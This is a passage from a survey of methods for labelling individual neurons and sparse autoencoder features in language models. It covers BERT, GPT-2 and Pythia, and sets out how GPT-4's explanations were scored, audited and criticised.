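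The tags label words much as Broden's concept masks label pixels. Both come from a closed list, so a list of parts of speech cannot show that a neuron responds to legal vocabulary. Dalvi and colleagues search in the opposite direction from Network Dissection, starting with a property and finding the neurons most strongly associated with it. The top neuron for months may respond to other things too, and a neuron that ranks low for every tag gets no label.

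*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) extended the method to newer models and acknowledged that the need for annotations limits it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two further objections. The first was that the same classifier both ranked the neurons and graded the ranking, so high accuracy did not necessarily mean that the ranking was good. They paired rankings with different classifiers in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another did with its own ranking.

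Their second objection was that a neuron can carry information that the model never uses. They tried a simpler ranking, by how much a neuron's average activation differs between values of an attribute, such as singular and plural. Changing the top neurons in this ranking had more effect on the model's own predictions about the attribute, although the ranking was not the best for training classifiers.

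### Matching units to words and phrases

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, started from the unit, as Network Dissection does, but needed no annotated concepts. They studied convolutional networks that read text character by character and had learned to classify or translate it. Their program labels a unit in four steps:

1. It averages the unit's activation over all positions in each training sentence and keeps the ten sentences with the highest averages.
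2. It splits these sentences into phrases, words and morphemes, which are the meaningful parts of words, such as "ball" and "s" in "balls". Each piece is a candidate label.
3. It repeats each candidate until the text is as long as an average sentence, for example "the ball the ball the ball".
4. It runs the repeated texts through the network and labels the unit with the three candidates that activate it most.

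One unit received the label "legal, law, legislative" and another "sure, know, aware". Na and colleagues repeated each candidate to make long and short candidates comparable. They had first tried deleting each candidate from a sentence and measuring how far the activation fell, but this favoured long phrases, since deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit". *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* objects that the repeated texts are often ungrammatical, so a unit that responds to repetition itself could seem to respond to a word.

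This method doesn't need a list of concepts written in advance, whereas adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in new images. But a unit's candidate labels come only from pieces of its own ten top-activating sentences. These pieces exclude punctuation, so the labels missed one unit's apparent response to commas. Another unit's top sentences shared only a general tone, and its labels included examples of that tone, such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", rather than a name for it. The method also never considers anything that activates a unit only moderately as a candidate.

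Na and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if repeating a single concept activated it at least as strongly as its top sentences did, and more than 90 percent of units passed. This test is lenient because the program averages the activation over all positions. If a unit responds to one word, that word may appear only once in a sentence of 20 words, but it makes up the whole of the repeated text. The results on ordinary sentences are better evidence. Training sentences that contained one of a unit's labels activated it more, on average, than random sentences did.

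They also examined why some concepts had many units. In the last layer of a news classifier, the number of units for a concept correlated at 0.73 with how often the concept appeared in the training data and at 0.49 with its usefulness, measured by how much it affected the classifier's error. Zhou and colleagues had found that usefulness mattered more than frequency for objects in a scene network. The two studies measured usefulness differently, so the different results may not reflect a difference between text and images.

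### An interpretability illusion for BERT

Most of these studies, like Mu and Andreas's formulas for sentence pairs in 2020, took each unit's label from a single body of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested what happens when the text changes but the model stays the same. They used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in all:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
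- 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia
- 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the 768 values that its final layer gives for this marker as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each value as a neuron. They also examined random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 values.

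Neuron 221 is their main example. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, its top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the dataset.

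To see how common this was, two annotators noted any property shared by the ten sentences in each set, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating, neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
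| Top-activating, random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-activating sets also covered more of the ten sentences, nearly seven on average, compared with five in the random sets. But a neuron's pattern often changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. It is not entirely clear how many neurons the annotators saw in every corpus, because the published results for the separate corpora add up to only 25 sets.

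### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora. Each covers a narrow range of possible sentences, and a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's 768 values. The most extreme Quora question in some direction may therefore have nothing in common with the most extreme sentence from a novel.

This explains why the patterns differ. They attribute the existence of any patterns at all to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, and so to share a topic or a form, even if the direction has no meaning. They call a concept "local" if its sentences merely form a cluster, "global" if it becomes more common along some direction everywhere, and "dataset-level" if it does so only within one corpus.

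They tested this explanation by checking whether the top sentences were as similar to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. They measured the overlap between the two distributions of similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. It was higher for directions with a pattern, as predicted, and the difference is unlikely to be chance, but both overlaps are tiny. Within single corpora, the difference was clear only for Quora and the novels. The result is consistent with the explanation but does not show that clustering accounts for most of the patterns.

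A few unusual sentences also ranked in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the 1 percent of questions furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10 percent, so these outliers were not its main cause.

The third cause is that annotators sometimes saw patterns that others did not. The most cautious annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction, and the least cautious recorded 1.6.

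### Whether the neurons have a meaning

Neuron 221 may respond to some property that all its top-activating sentences share but that no single corpus reveals, or it may have no consistent meaning. The top-activating sentences cannot show which is true, because in either case they would form neat patterns that change with the corpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some evidence that neurons have consistent meanings across corpora. They divided the sentences in each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Depending on the corpus, it did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. The pattern held in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would give for all four. The words were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "that".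 Some neurons therefore respond to something consistent across corpora, but a trend in the frequency of a common word is far from enough to label a neuron.

The random directions, however, produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten sentences is no evidence that a neuron is special. In AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that rotating the units removed 80 percent of the unique detectors. The two tests differ too much to show that neurons mean less in text models than in image models. Network Dissection required overlap with a named concept across a whole dataset, which is much harder to achieve than a shared pattern among ten sentences.

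*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) interprets the study as showing that no concept found in a single dataset reflects what a neuron encodes. This is a fair reading for neurons like 221, but the study covered only one value per sentence in the final layer and checked two earlier layers informally. It did not examine activations on individual words or the values inside BERT's feed-forward parts.

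Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that a mixed corpus may help, and uses The Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets. It also studies only neurons associated with predicting one particular token, which should behave more consistently. However, it notes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

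That may happen often. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one corpus with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, merging the two corpora would have filled the top ten entirely with sentences from one of them. A researcher would then see a single clear pattern, with no sign that the neuron's top sentences in the other corpus followed a different one.

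## 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI released a label for every neuron in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from 2019. The model's 48 layers have 6,400 of these neurons each, for a total of 307,200, about 220 times the number of units in AlexNet's convolutional layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the labels and then to grade them. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues' ranking, their method needs no list of properties. Its labels can also contain words that appear in none of a neuron's top-activating texts, which was not possible with Na and colleagues' method.

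### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the probing dataset as 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long. The program records every neuron's activation on every token and then takes each neuron through three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4, as the explainer, reads the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations. Each token has its activation beside it, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0. For neurons that are active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt picks out the non-zero activations so that long runs of zeros do not bury them. GPT-4 then writes a short label.
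2. **Simulate.** GPT-4, now as the simulator, receives the label and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token.
3. **Score.** The program computes the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens in these excerpts. This is the simulation score.

Summaries of the paper differ on how many excerpts the explainer received. Lee and colleagues and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) give five. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, gives the top 20 out of 50,000. Twenty may be the number of top-activating excerpts the program kept for each neuron, with some reserved for scoring. Five out of 60,000 is one excerpt in 12,000.

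Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, found a neuron that responds to "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", but not to "stop" in general. It illustrates how scoring works and what scoring can miss. Suppose its label is "the word 'stop'". The activations in this table are invented, and "don't" counts as one token for simplicity.

| | Please | don't | stop | the | music | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
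| True activation | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test also contains six tokens of unrelated text, whose true and predicted activations are all 0, the correlation over the 12 tokens is 0.98. Adding the sentence "We stop at the next station" lowers the correlation over all 18 tokens to 0.66, because the simulator predicts 10 for "stop" while the neuron stays at 0 throughout. The label is equally wrong in both cases, but its score depends on whether the test includes an ordinary "stop".

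### Top-activating and random texts

Random texts alone make a poor test because many neurons are rarely active. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, and its activations are spread independently through the text, it has a 73 percent chance of being inactive on all 320. The true activations are then all the same, so the correlation is undefined.

Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. This top-and-random sampling guarantees that the neuron is active somewhere in the test. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues also wanted to know how well their method would work if somebody solved the problem of polysemantic neurons, which may have no short, correct label. The strongest activations are more likely to share a single meaning, so including many of them reduces the effect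 of polysemanticity on the score.

This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it makes the score a weak measure of how much of a neuron's behaviour a label covers. As in the example of cat faces and cars, a neuron's weaker responses may not appear in its top-activating texts, and they probably won't appear in five random texts either.

Top-and-random sampling also affected which prompts seemed best. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, showing the explainer more than five excerpts did not significantly raise scores, and including weaker activations lowered them. The drop would be expected even if weaker activations made the labels more complete, because half the test texts come from the very top of the activation range.

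The research group EleutherAI notes that simulation scoring favours recall (here, on the top-activating texts) and that random texts are a weak check on precision. Every top-activating text for the neuron above contains "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" predicts the neuron's activity in all of them. Mixing top-activating and random texts creates another weakness, which *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured on 400 of the neurons. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity throughout the five top-activating texts scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

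### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

Correlation shows whether a label predicts a neuron's activations, but not whether the errors matter to the model. Ablation scoring measures this by putting the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the true ones. If the label captures what matters about the neuron, GPT-2's predictions of the next token should hardly change. The score is

1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))].

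Here m(x) gives the model's probabilities for the next token at each position in text x. Setting n = s(x) replaces neuron n's activations with the simulated ones, and setting n = μ replaces them with the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, over the positions in the text, and E averages over texts.

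The denominator is how much the output changes when the neuron carries no information about the text. If that change is 0.010 and the simulation causes a change of 0.006, the score is 0.4. If the simulation causes a change larger than the denominator, the score is negative.

Ablation scoring requires the simulated values to be on the same scale as the neuron's own activations, so the program first multiplies the predictions by one number and adds another. Correlation scoring does not need this step, because doubling every prediction or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. Bills and colleagues derived the two numbers from the correlation between predicted and true activations. Oikarinen and Weng used a version of ablation scoring as the stricter test in Linear Explanations. They found that choosing the numbers to maximise the ablation score gave noticeably better results but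 took more computation.

Ablation scoring took too much compute for routine use. Bills and colleagues compared it with correlation and concluded that correlation was a reasonable substitute. Their comparison supports using correlation as a general guide to label quality, but a high correlation doesn't prove that a particular label describes what the neuron contributes.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a worry that GPT-4 might write labels that work as a code, which the simulator could use but a person could not understand. When Bills and colleagues had people compare labels, however, people preferred the ones with higher scores. Bills and colleagues also made "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activation that fit a known label, so that they could test an explainer against a correct answer, which real neurons do not have.

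### What came from vision research

Cammarata, who had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, had earlier co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 work on units in image networks. Gabriel Goh, another co-author of *Zoom In*, suggested an activation function for one experiment, and Chris Olah, its first author, is thanked in the acknowledgements. Ilya Sutskever, who contributed ideas to the project, had co-authored earlier work on text, the 2017 paper on the sentiment neuron.

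Later papers trace the method to vision research too. Lee and colleagues describe it as similar to earlier automatic methods for vision models. Chen begins the history of unit description with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, and credits Bills and colleagues with introducing explanation followed by simulation for neurons in language models.

The explanation step closely resembles MILAN's, with GPT-4 in place of the trained captioning model. GPT-4 needed only a few worked examples in its prompt instead of thousands of human descriptions. It also received the activations as numbers, so it could in principle distinguish a strong response from a moderate one.

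Simulation, which William Saunders devised, was a larger change. Network Dissection relied on annotators to outline each concept in advance. In simulation, a model predicts where a label applies, so the method can test any label written as a sentence. This adds a source of error, because a good label can score badly if the simulator applies it incorrectly.

Vision researchers then adopted the test. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP as the simulator, which takes much less compute to run than GPT-4, so they could test each label on 10,000 images instead of ten short texts.

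### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Most of the labels scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* gives an average score of 0.15. OpenAI's summary of the work reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about one in 300. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 such neurons in the released data, or 0.6 percent. OpenAI says a score this high means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is a narrower claim than saying that the label describes the neuron.

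OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring ones were mostly in early layers. For example, GPT-4 labelled neuron 131 in layer 5, a fairly early layer, as responding to citations. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, treats the neuron's activity on a reference to the *Testament of Moses* as confirmation of the label. One matching text is weak evidence, since the same text would also fit labels such as "religious books" or "numbers in brackets".

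Scores fell in later layers and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because later layers are harder to explain.

GPT-4's labels scored lower than labels written by people, so better labels could raise the scores. But human labels scored low too, so poor labels can't be the only cause. Some neurons may not fit any short description, or the simulator may predict poorly. Atkinson and Feucht say it had not reached human performance. A low score does not show which of these is responsible.

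Some scores were low because a neuron responded to a word only in certain contexts. To find such neurons, Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation on each token from its average activation on that token elsewhere. The table ignores context, so a neuron whose activations it predicts badly may depend on the surrounding words. This comparison helped them find neurons that respond to similes. They also found a neuron that responds when a pattern in the text breaks.

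More capable explainers wrote labels that scored higher, though the improvement was gradual. Training models with different activation functions (the rules that turn a neuron's input into its activation) also raised scores.

Revising the labels also improved them. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, the program measured the neuron's activation on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label based on the results. For the label "the word 'stop'", "We stop at the next station" would be a useful counterexample if the neuron did not activate on it, and the top-activating texts would not contain such a sentence. Revision was a fixed stage added to the three steps, whereas MAIA later chose its own experiments.

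Lee and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would improve the explanations. The original prompt, with a number after every token, was hard to read and averaged 2,338 tokens. Their simplest alternative showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations, and averaged 959. The table gives average scores for neurons drawn at random from all layers. The simulator was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, because the public version of GPT-4 did not provide the token probabilities that simulation requires.

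| Explainer | Original prompt | Text and list of active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

The simpler prompt helped the weaker explainer but made almost no difference to GPT-4, so an awkward prompt layout was not the main reason for GPT-4's low scores.

In the same study, five authors rated labels for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original data, judging each label against a display of the neuron's activations. GPT-4's labels from the original prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5, though labels for neurons of this kind had an average simulation score of only 0.23. As in the crowd studies of vision units, a label can look convincing beside examples of a neuron's activations and still predict its activations poorly.

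### Searching for directions that are easier to explain

If neurons are hard to explain because they are polysemantic, some other way of dividing up a layer might give better units. Gao's experiments searched for directions, which are weighted mixtures of a layer's values. The search starts with a random direction and alternates between two steps:

1. The program treats the direction as a unit, and the explainer and simulator produce a label and a set of predicted activations for it.
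2. The program holds these predictions fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the direction's activations closer to them.

The second step is possible because, with the predictions fixed, the correlation changes smoothly as the weights change, so the program can calculate which small adjustment to the weights would raise the correlation most. Each round changes the direction to fit its label better, and the next round starts with a new label for the changed direction.

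In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the directions' average is higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of the neurons that the original method explained.

The result shows that GPT-4 can describe the strongest activations of some directions in a layer far better than those of a typical neuron. It does not show that GPT-2 uses these directions as units, since the search selects them by the same score used to evaluate them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also found that even random directions in BERT can have top-activating sentences with a clear theme. Sparse autoencoders later avoided part of this problem by learning their directions from the activations alone.

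### An audit of the best labels

The released data let other researchers check the labels. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8, so they audited only labels that GPT-4 had scored very highly. They held each label to their "all and only" standard and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the list would include "2001" and might include "the year before 2002". To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

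Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The average F1 score, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons from the same layer had an F1 score of 0.00, so the original labels did contain information about their neurons. But on average, a neuron did not respond to about a third of the phrases that fitted its label, and the label left out about half of the inputs that activated the neuron.

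The errors often followed a pattern. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not respond to days without "on" before them. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to "major" and "significant" as to "minor" and "insignificant". Among 100 labels with recall errors, Huang and colleagues found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of its label. In most cases, the missed inputs formed a coherent concept unrelated to the label, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

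F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these labels a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. However, all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and the correlation within such a narrow range can be close to zero even if labels scoring 0.9 are generally much better than labels scoring 0.2.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can score so well with an example. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If both years count equally, the label's precision is 0.5. The five top-activating texts all contain "2000", which the label predicts correctly. The score can reveal the error only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contains it, the probability that none of the five does is

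(1 − p)⁵.

For p = 0.1 percent, this is 0.999⁵ = 0.995, so the test misses the error 99.5 percent of the time, and the label can receive a perfect score. Even if one text in 100 contained "2001", the test would miss the error 95 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, a 95 percent chance of catching the error would require about 3,000 random texts.

The same arithmetic applies to inputs that a label leaves out. If a neuron also responds moderately to something found in one text in 1,000, those texts activate it too weakly to rank among the top-activating texts and are too rare to be likely to appear in the random sample. Top-and-random sampling can therefore miss low recall as well as low precision, unless the omitted inputs are common or activate the neuron very strongly.

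The audit's figures depend on its design. Its test sentences were written around a list of phrases, which gave rare phrases as much weight as common ones, so precision on ordinary text could be higher or lower than 0.64. The audit also counted every positive activation, a stricter test than OpenAI's claim required, since OpenAI's summary referred only to a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Neither choice explains the errors in labels such as "days of the week", which misidentified the condition that activated the neuron.

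Some labels were too vague to test precisely. More than 30 percent of the labels in the full dataset contained "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, or only the ingredients of pizza. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. Mu and Andreas's logical formulas are precise in this way, but they can only use concepts from a fixed vocabulary.

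### Swapping activations between texts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2's behaviour as their labels suggest. GPT-2 correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from this text into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001" instead of "2024". They call this an interchange intervention, and measured how often it changed the output as predicted over 256 pairs of texts for each task.

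The tasks covered numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. Labels that mentioned these concepts made up about 27 percent of the dataset. For each concept, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by the scores of the relevant labels and swapped growing shares of them, starting with the highest-scoring. They did the same with random neurons and with neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the task's own texts, and compared the results.

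On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by label had no more effect than swapping random ones. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than choosing neurons by how well they tracked the concept. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that tracked a concept best accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect, so the layer contained smaller groups of neurons that mattered but that could not be found from the labels. The tracking method had an advantage, however, because its neurons could be chosen using the test texts.

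Swapping a single neuron did not reliably change the output in any task tested. This makes the test a weaker check on individual labels, because even a perfectly labelled neuron could have too little influence to pass. By contrast, a small group of units chosen by label had a clear effect in Bau and colleagues' church generator. GPT-2 may spread its computation over many more neurons, or the labels may describe what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the output.

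OpenAI had warned about this second possibility. Its summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be either signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. The label would be the same in both cases. OpenAI also acknowledged that neurons may represent many concepts at once or concepts for which people have no words, and that labels may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation. Gao had noticed during the project that many explanations were too broad.

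The method's developers were therefore already partly aware of the problems Huang and colleagues raised. Two of the developers, Saunders and Henk Tillman, discussed the evaluation with Huang's team. The audit showed that these problems affected even the highest-scoring 0.6 percent of labels.

### SASC tests labels on texts written to match

Singh, Hsu and colleagues published a different method the same month, in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on any function that turns a text into a number, whether a neuron or the response of a small region of the brain in a scan. It labels a unit in two steps:

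1. The program finds the short phrases in a reference corpus that activate the unit most, and a language model summarises a sample of them to produce candidate labels.
2. The language model writes new texts that match each label. The score is the unit's average output on these texts minus its average on unrelated ones, divided by the standard deviation of its output.

A score of 1 means that texts matching the label raise the unit's output by one standard deviation. Since the test texts come from the label, a rare word such as "2001" is likely to appear in them if the label mentions it. SASC is therefore better than top-and-random sampling at catching labels that are too broad. However, its score is a poor measure of recall, because a label that names only one of three things a unit responds to can still produce texts that activate the unit strongly.

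Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC recovered 88 percent of the correct labels in a test on artificial units whose function was known. The figure was about 67 percent with a restricted corpus or heavy noise. They caution that the reference corpus came from the same dataset as the test's correct labels, which may have made the task easier.

For BERT, Singh and colleagues labelled "transformer factors" instead of single neurons. These factors are entries in a large learned dictionary, and the model's activations are rewritten as sums of a few of them, an early method related to the sparse autoencoder. SASC's labels for the factors scored higher than human ones by its own measure, though scores again fell in later layers. Some factors also helped classify text. For example, one labelled as responding to professional sports teams contributed strongly to recognising sports news.

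## 2023 to 2026: Labels for sparse autoencoder features

The transformer factors that Singh and colleagues labelled in BERT came from a learned dictionary of directions. Later in 2023, two research groups built such dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and labelled the entries much as Bills and colleagues had labelled neurons. They hoped to replace polysemantic neurons with units that each respond to one thing. In an example from Anthropic, one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short label fits it.

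### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from superposition, a possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A layer that outputs 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than 512 concepts in that layer by using directions that overlap slightly. Overlapping directions interfere, so this works only if few of the concepts are present at once. Under this hypothesis, each neuron contributes to many directions and so responds to many concepts.

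An SAE tries to recover the directions. It takes the vector x of a layer's activations on one token and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ cᵢfᵢ.

Each row of M is the direction fᵢ of one feature, and there can be many more features than the layer has values. The first line measures how far x points in each direction, adds an adjustable offset b, and sets negative results to 0. This gives the feature activations cᵢ. The second line tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

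‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is α times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes the SAE to use only a few features for each token. All directions have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the second term by combining long directions with small activations.

A small example shows why this should produce features that are easy to label. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and citations set them to (1, 0), Korean text to (0, 1), and dialogue to (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to citations and dialogue, and the second to Korean text and dialogue. An SAE could rebuild the dialogue vector from 0.71 of the citation direction and 0.71 of the Korean direction, or from one dialogue feature with an activation of 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 1.42α with two features and α with one. Training therefore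 favours the dialogue feature, which can be labelled with one word.

An SAE learns its features from activations alone, unlike Gao's search for explainable directions in GPT-2. Each feature has one value per token, as a neuron does, so methods for labelling neurons also work on features.

An SAE loses some of the information in the activations it reconstructs. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40 (higher values mean worse predictions). Even perfect labels for every feature would not describe the lost information.

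### Explaining and simulating features

To label features, Cunningham and colleagues ran 50,000 text fragments through the model and kept the 20 that activated each feature most. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of these. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other top-activating fragments and five random ones, the same mixture as in Bills and colleagues' GPT-2 study. They used random fragments only if the feature's activation varied within them, which excluded fragments where it never activated, even though these often reveal that a label is too broad.

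"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) compared 150 SAE features in each layer with the same number of directions from other sources, including random directions and independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. The SAE features scored far higher in early layers, but by layer 4 they did about as well as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. On random fragments alone, all scores were much lower, but the SAE features still did best, especially in early layers.

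Individual scores varied widely. The first five features in the dictionary for layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored −0.11 was labelled "actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to almost any sentence.

Most of this comparison used the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, rather than neurons. Single dimensions of the residual stream were no easier to label than random directions. In the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, many features scored higher than neurons, but many others never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to label.

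Cunningham and colleagues also examined the full activation range of a few features that respond to particular tokens. One was active mainly on apostrophes, and its weaker activations included other punctuation. The highest activations of a single residual stream dimension were also on apostrophes, but its middle and lower activations were mostly on other things. Two more features responded to apostrophes, one in words such as "we'll" and the other in words such as "don't". The label "apostrophes" would seem to fit the top-activating examples of all three features, but it would be too broad for each.

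Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). For comparison, they had a person rate the model's neurons on a scale up to 14. Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

According to EleutherAI, Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer 49 examples from different quantiles of a feature's activations (equal-sized groups ordered from weak to strong). Its explanations could therefore also cover inputs that activate the feature only moderately.

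In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe their labelling method as similar to that of Bills and colleagues. They add that Templeton and colleagues needed simpler tests than simulation to check labels on more examples.

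### The cost of testing millions of labels

SAEs for large models can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. Paulo and colleagues, a team mostly from EleutherAI, estimated that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, could write labels for a million features for about $200. Testing the labels would cost far more. The table gives their estimates for 100,000 features with 100 examples each.

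| Test | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |

Simulating all tokens at once requires token probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not supply, so researchers using those models would have to use a more expensive form of simulation. Detection and fuzzing are cheaper because the scoring model gives one yes-or-no answer for each text instead of a number for each token.

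In detection, the scorer is given a label and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, either the ones that activated the feature or other tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and labels taken from other features at random scored 0.51.

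Both tests measure how well a label distinguishes texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, ignoring how strongly the feature activates. Paulo and colleagues defend this by arguing that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all.

They also tried two tests that need no yes-or-no answers. Embedding scoring turns the label and the texts into vectors and checks whether texts that activate the feature lie closer to the label than texts that don't. It costs about $50 for 100,000 features. Surprisal scoring checks whether reading the label helps a language model predict activating texts more than it helps with other texts. A fifth test, intervention scoring, is for labels that describe how a feature affects the model's output.

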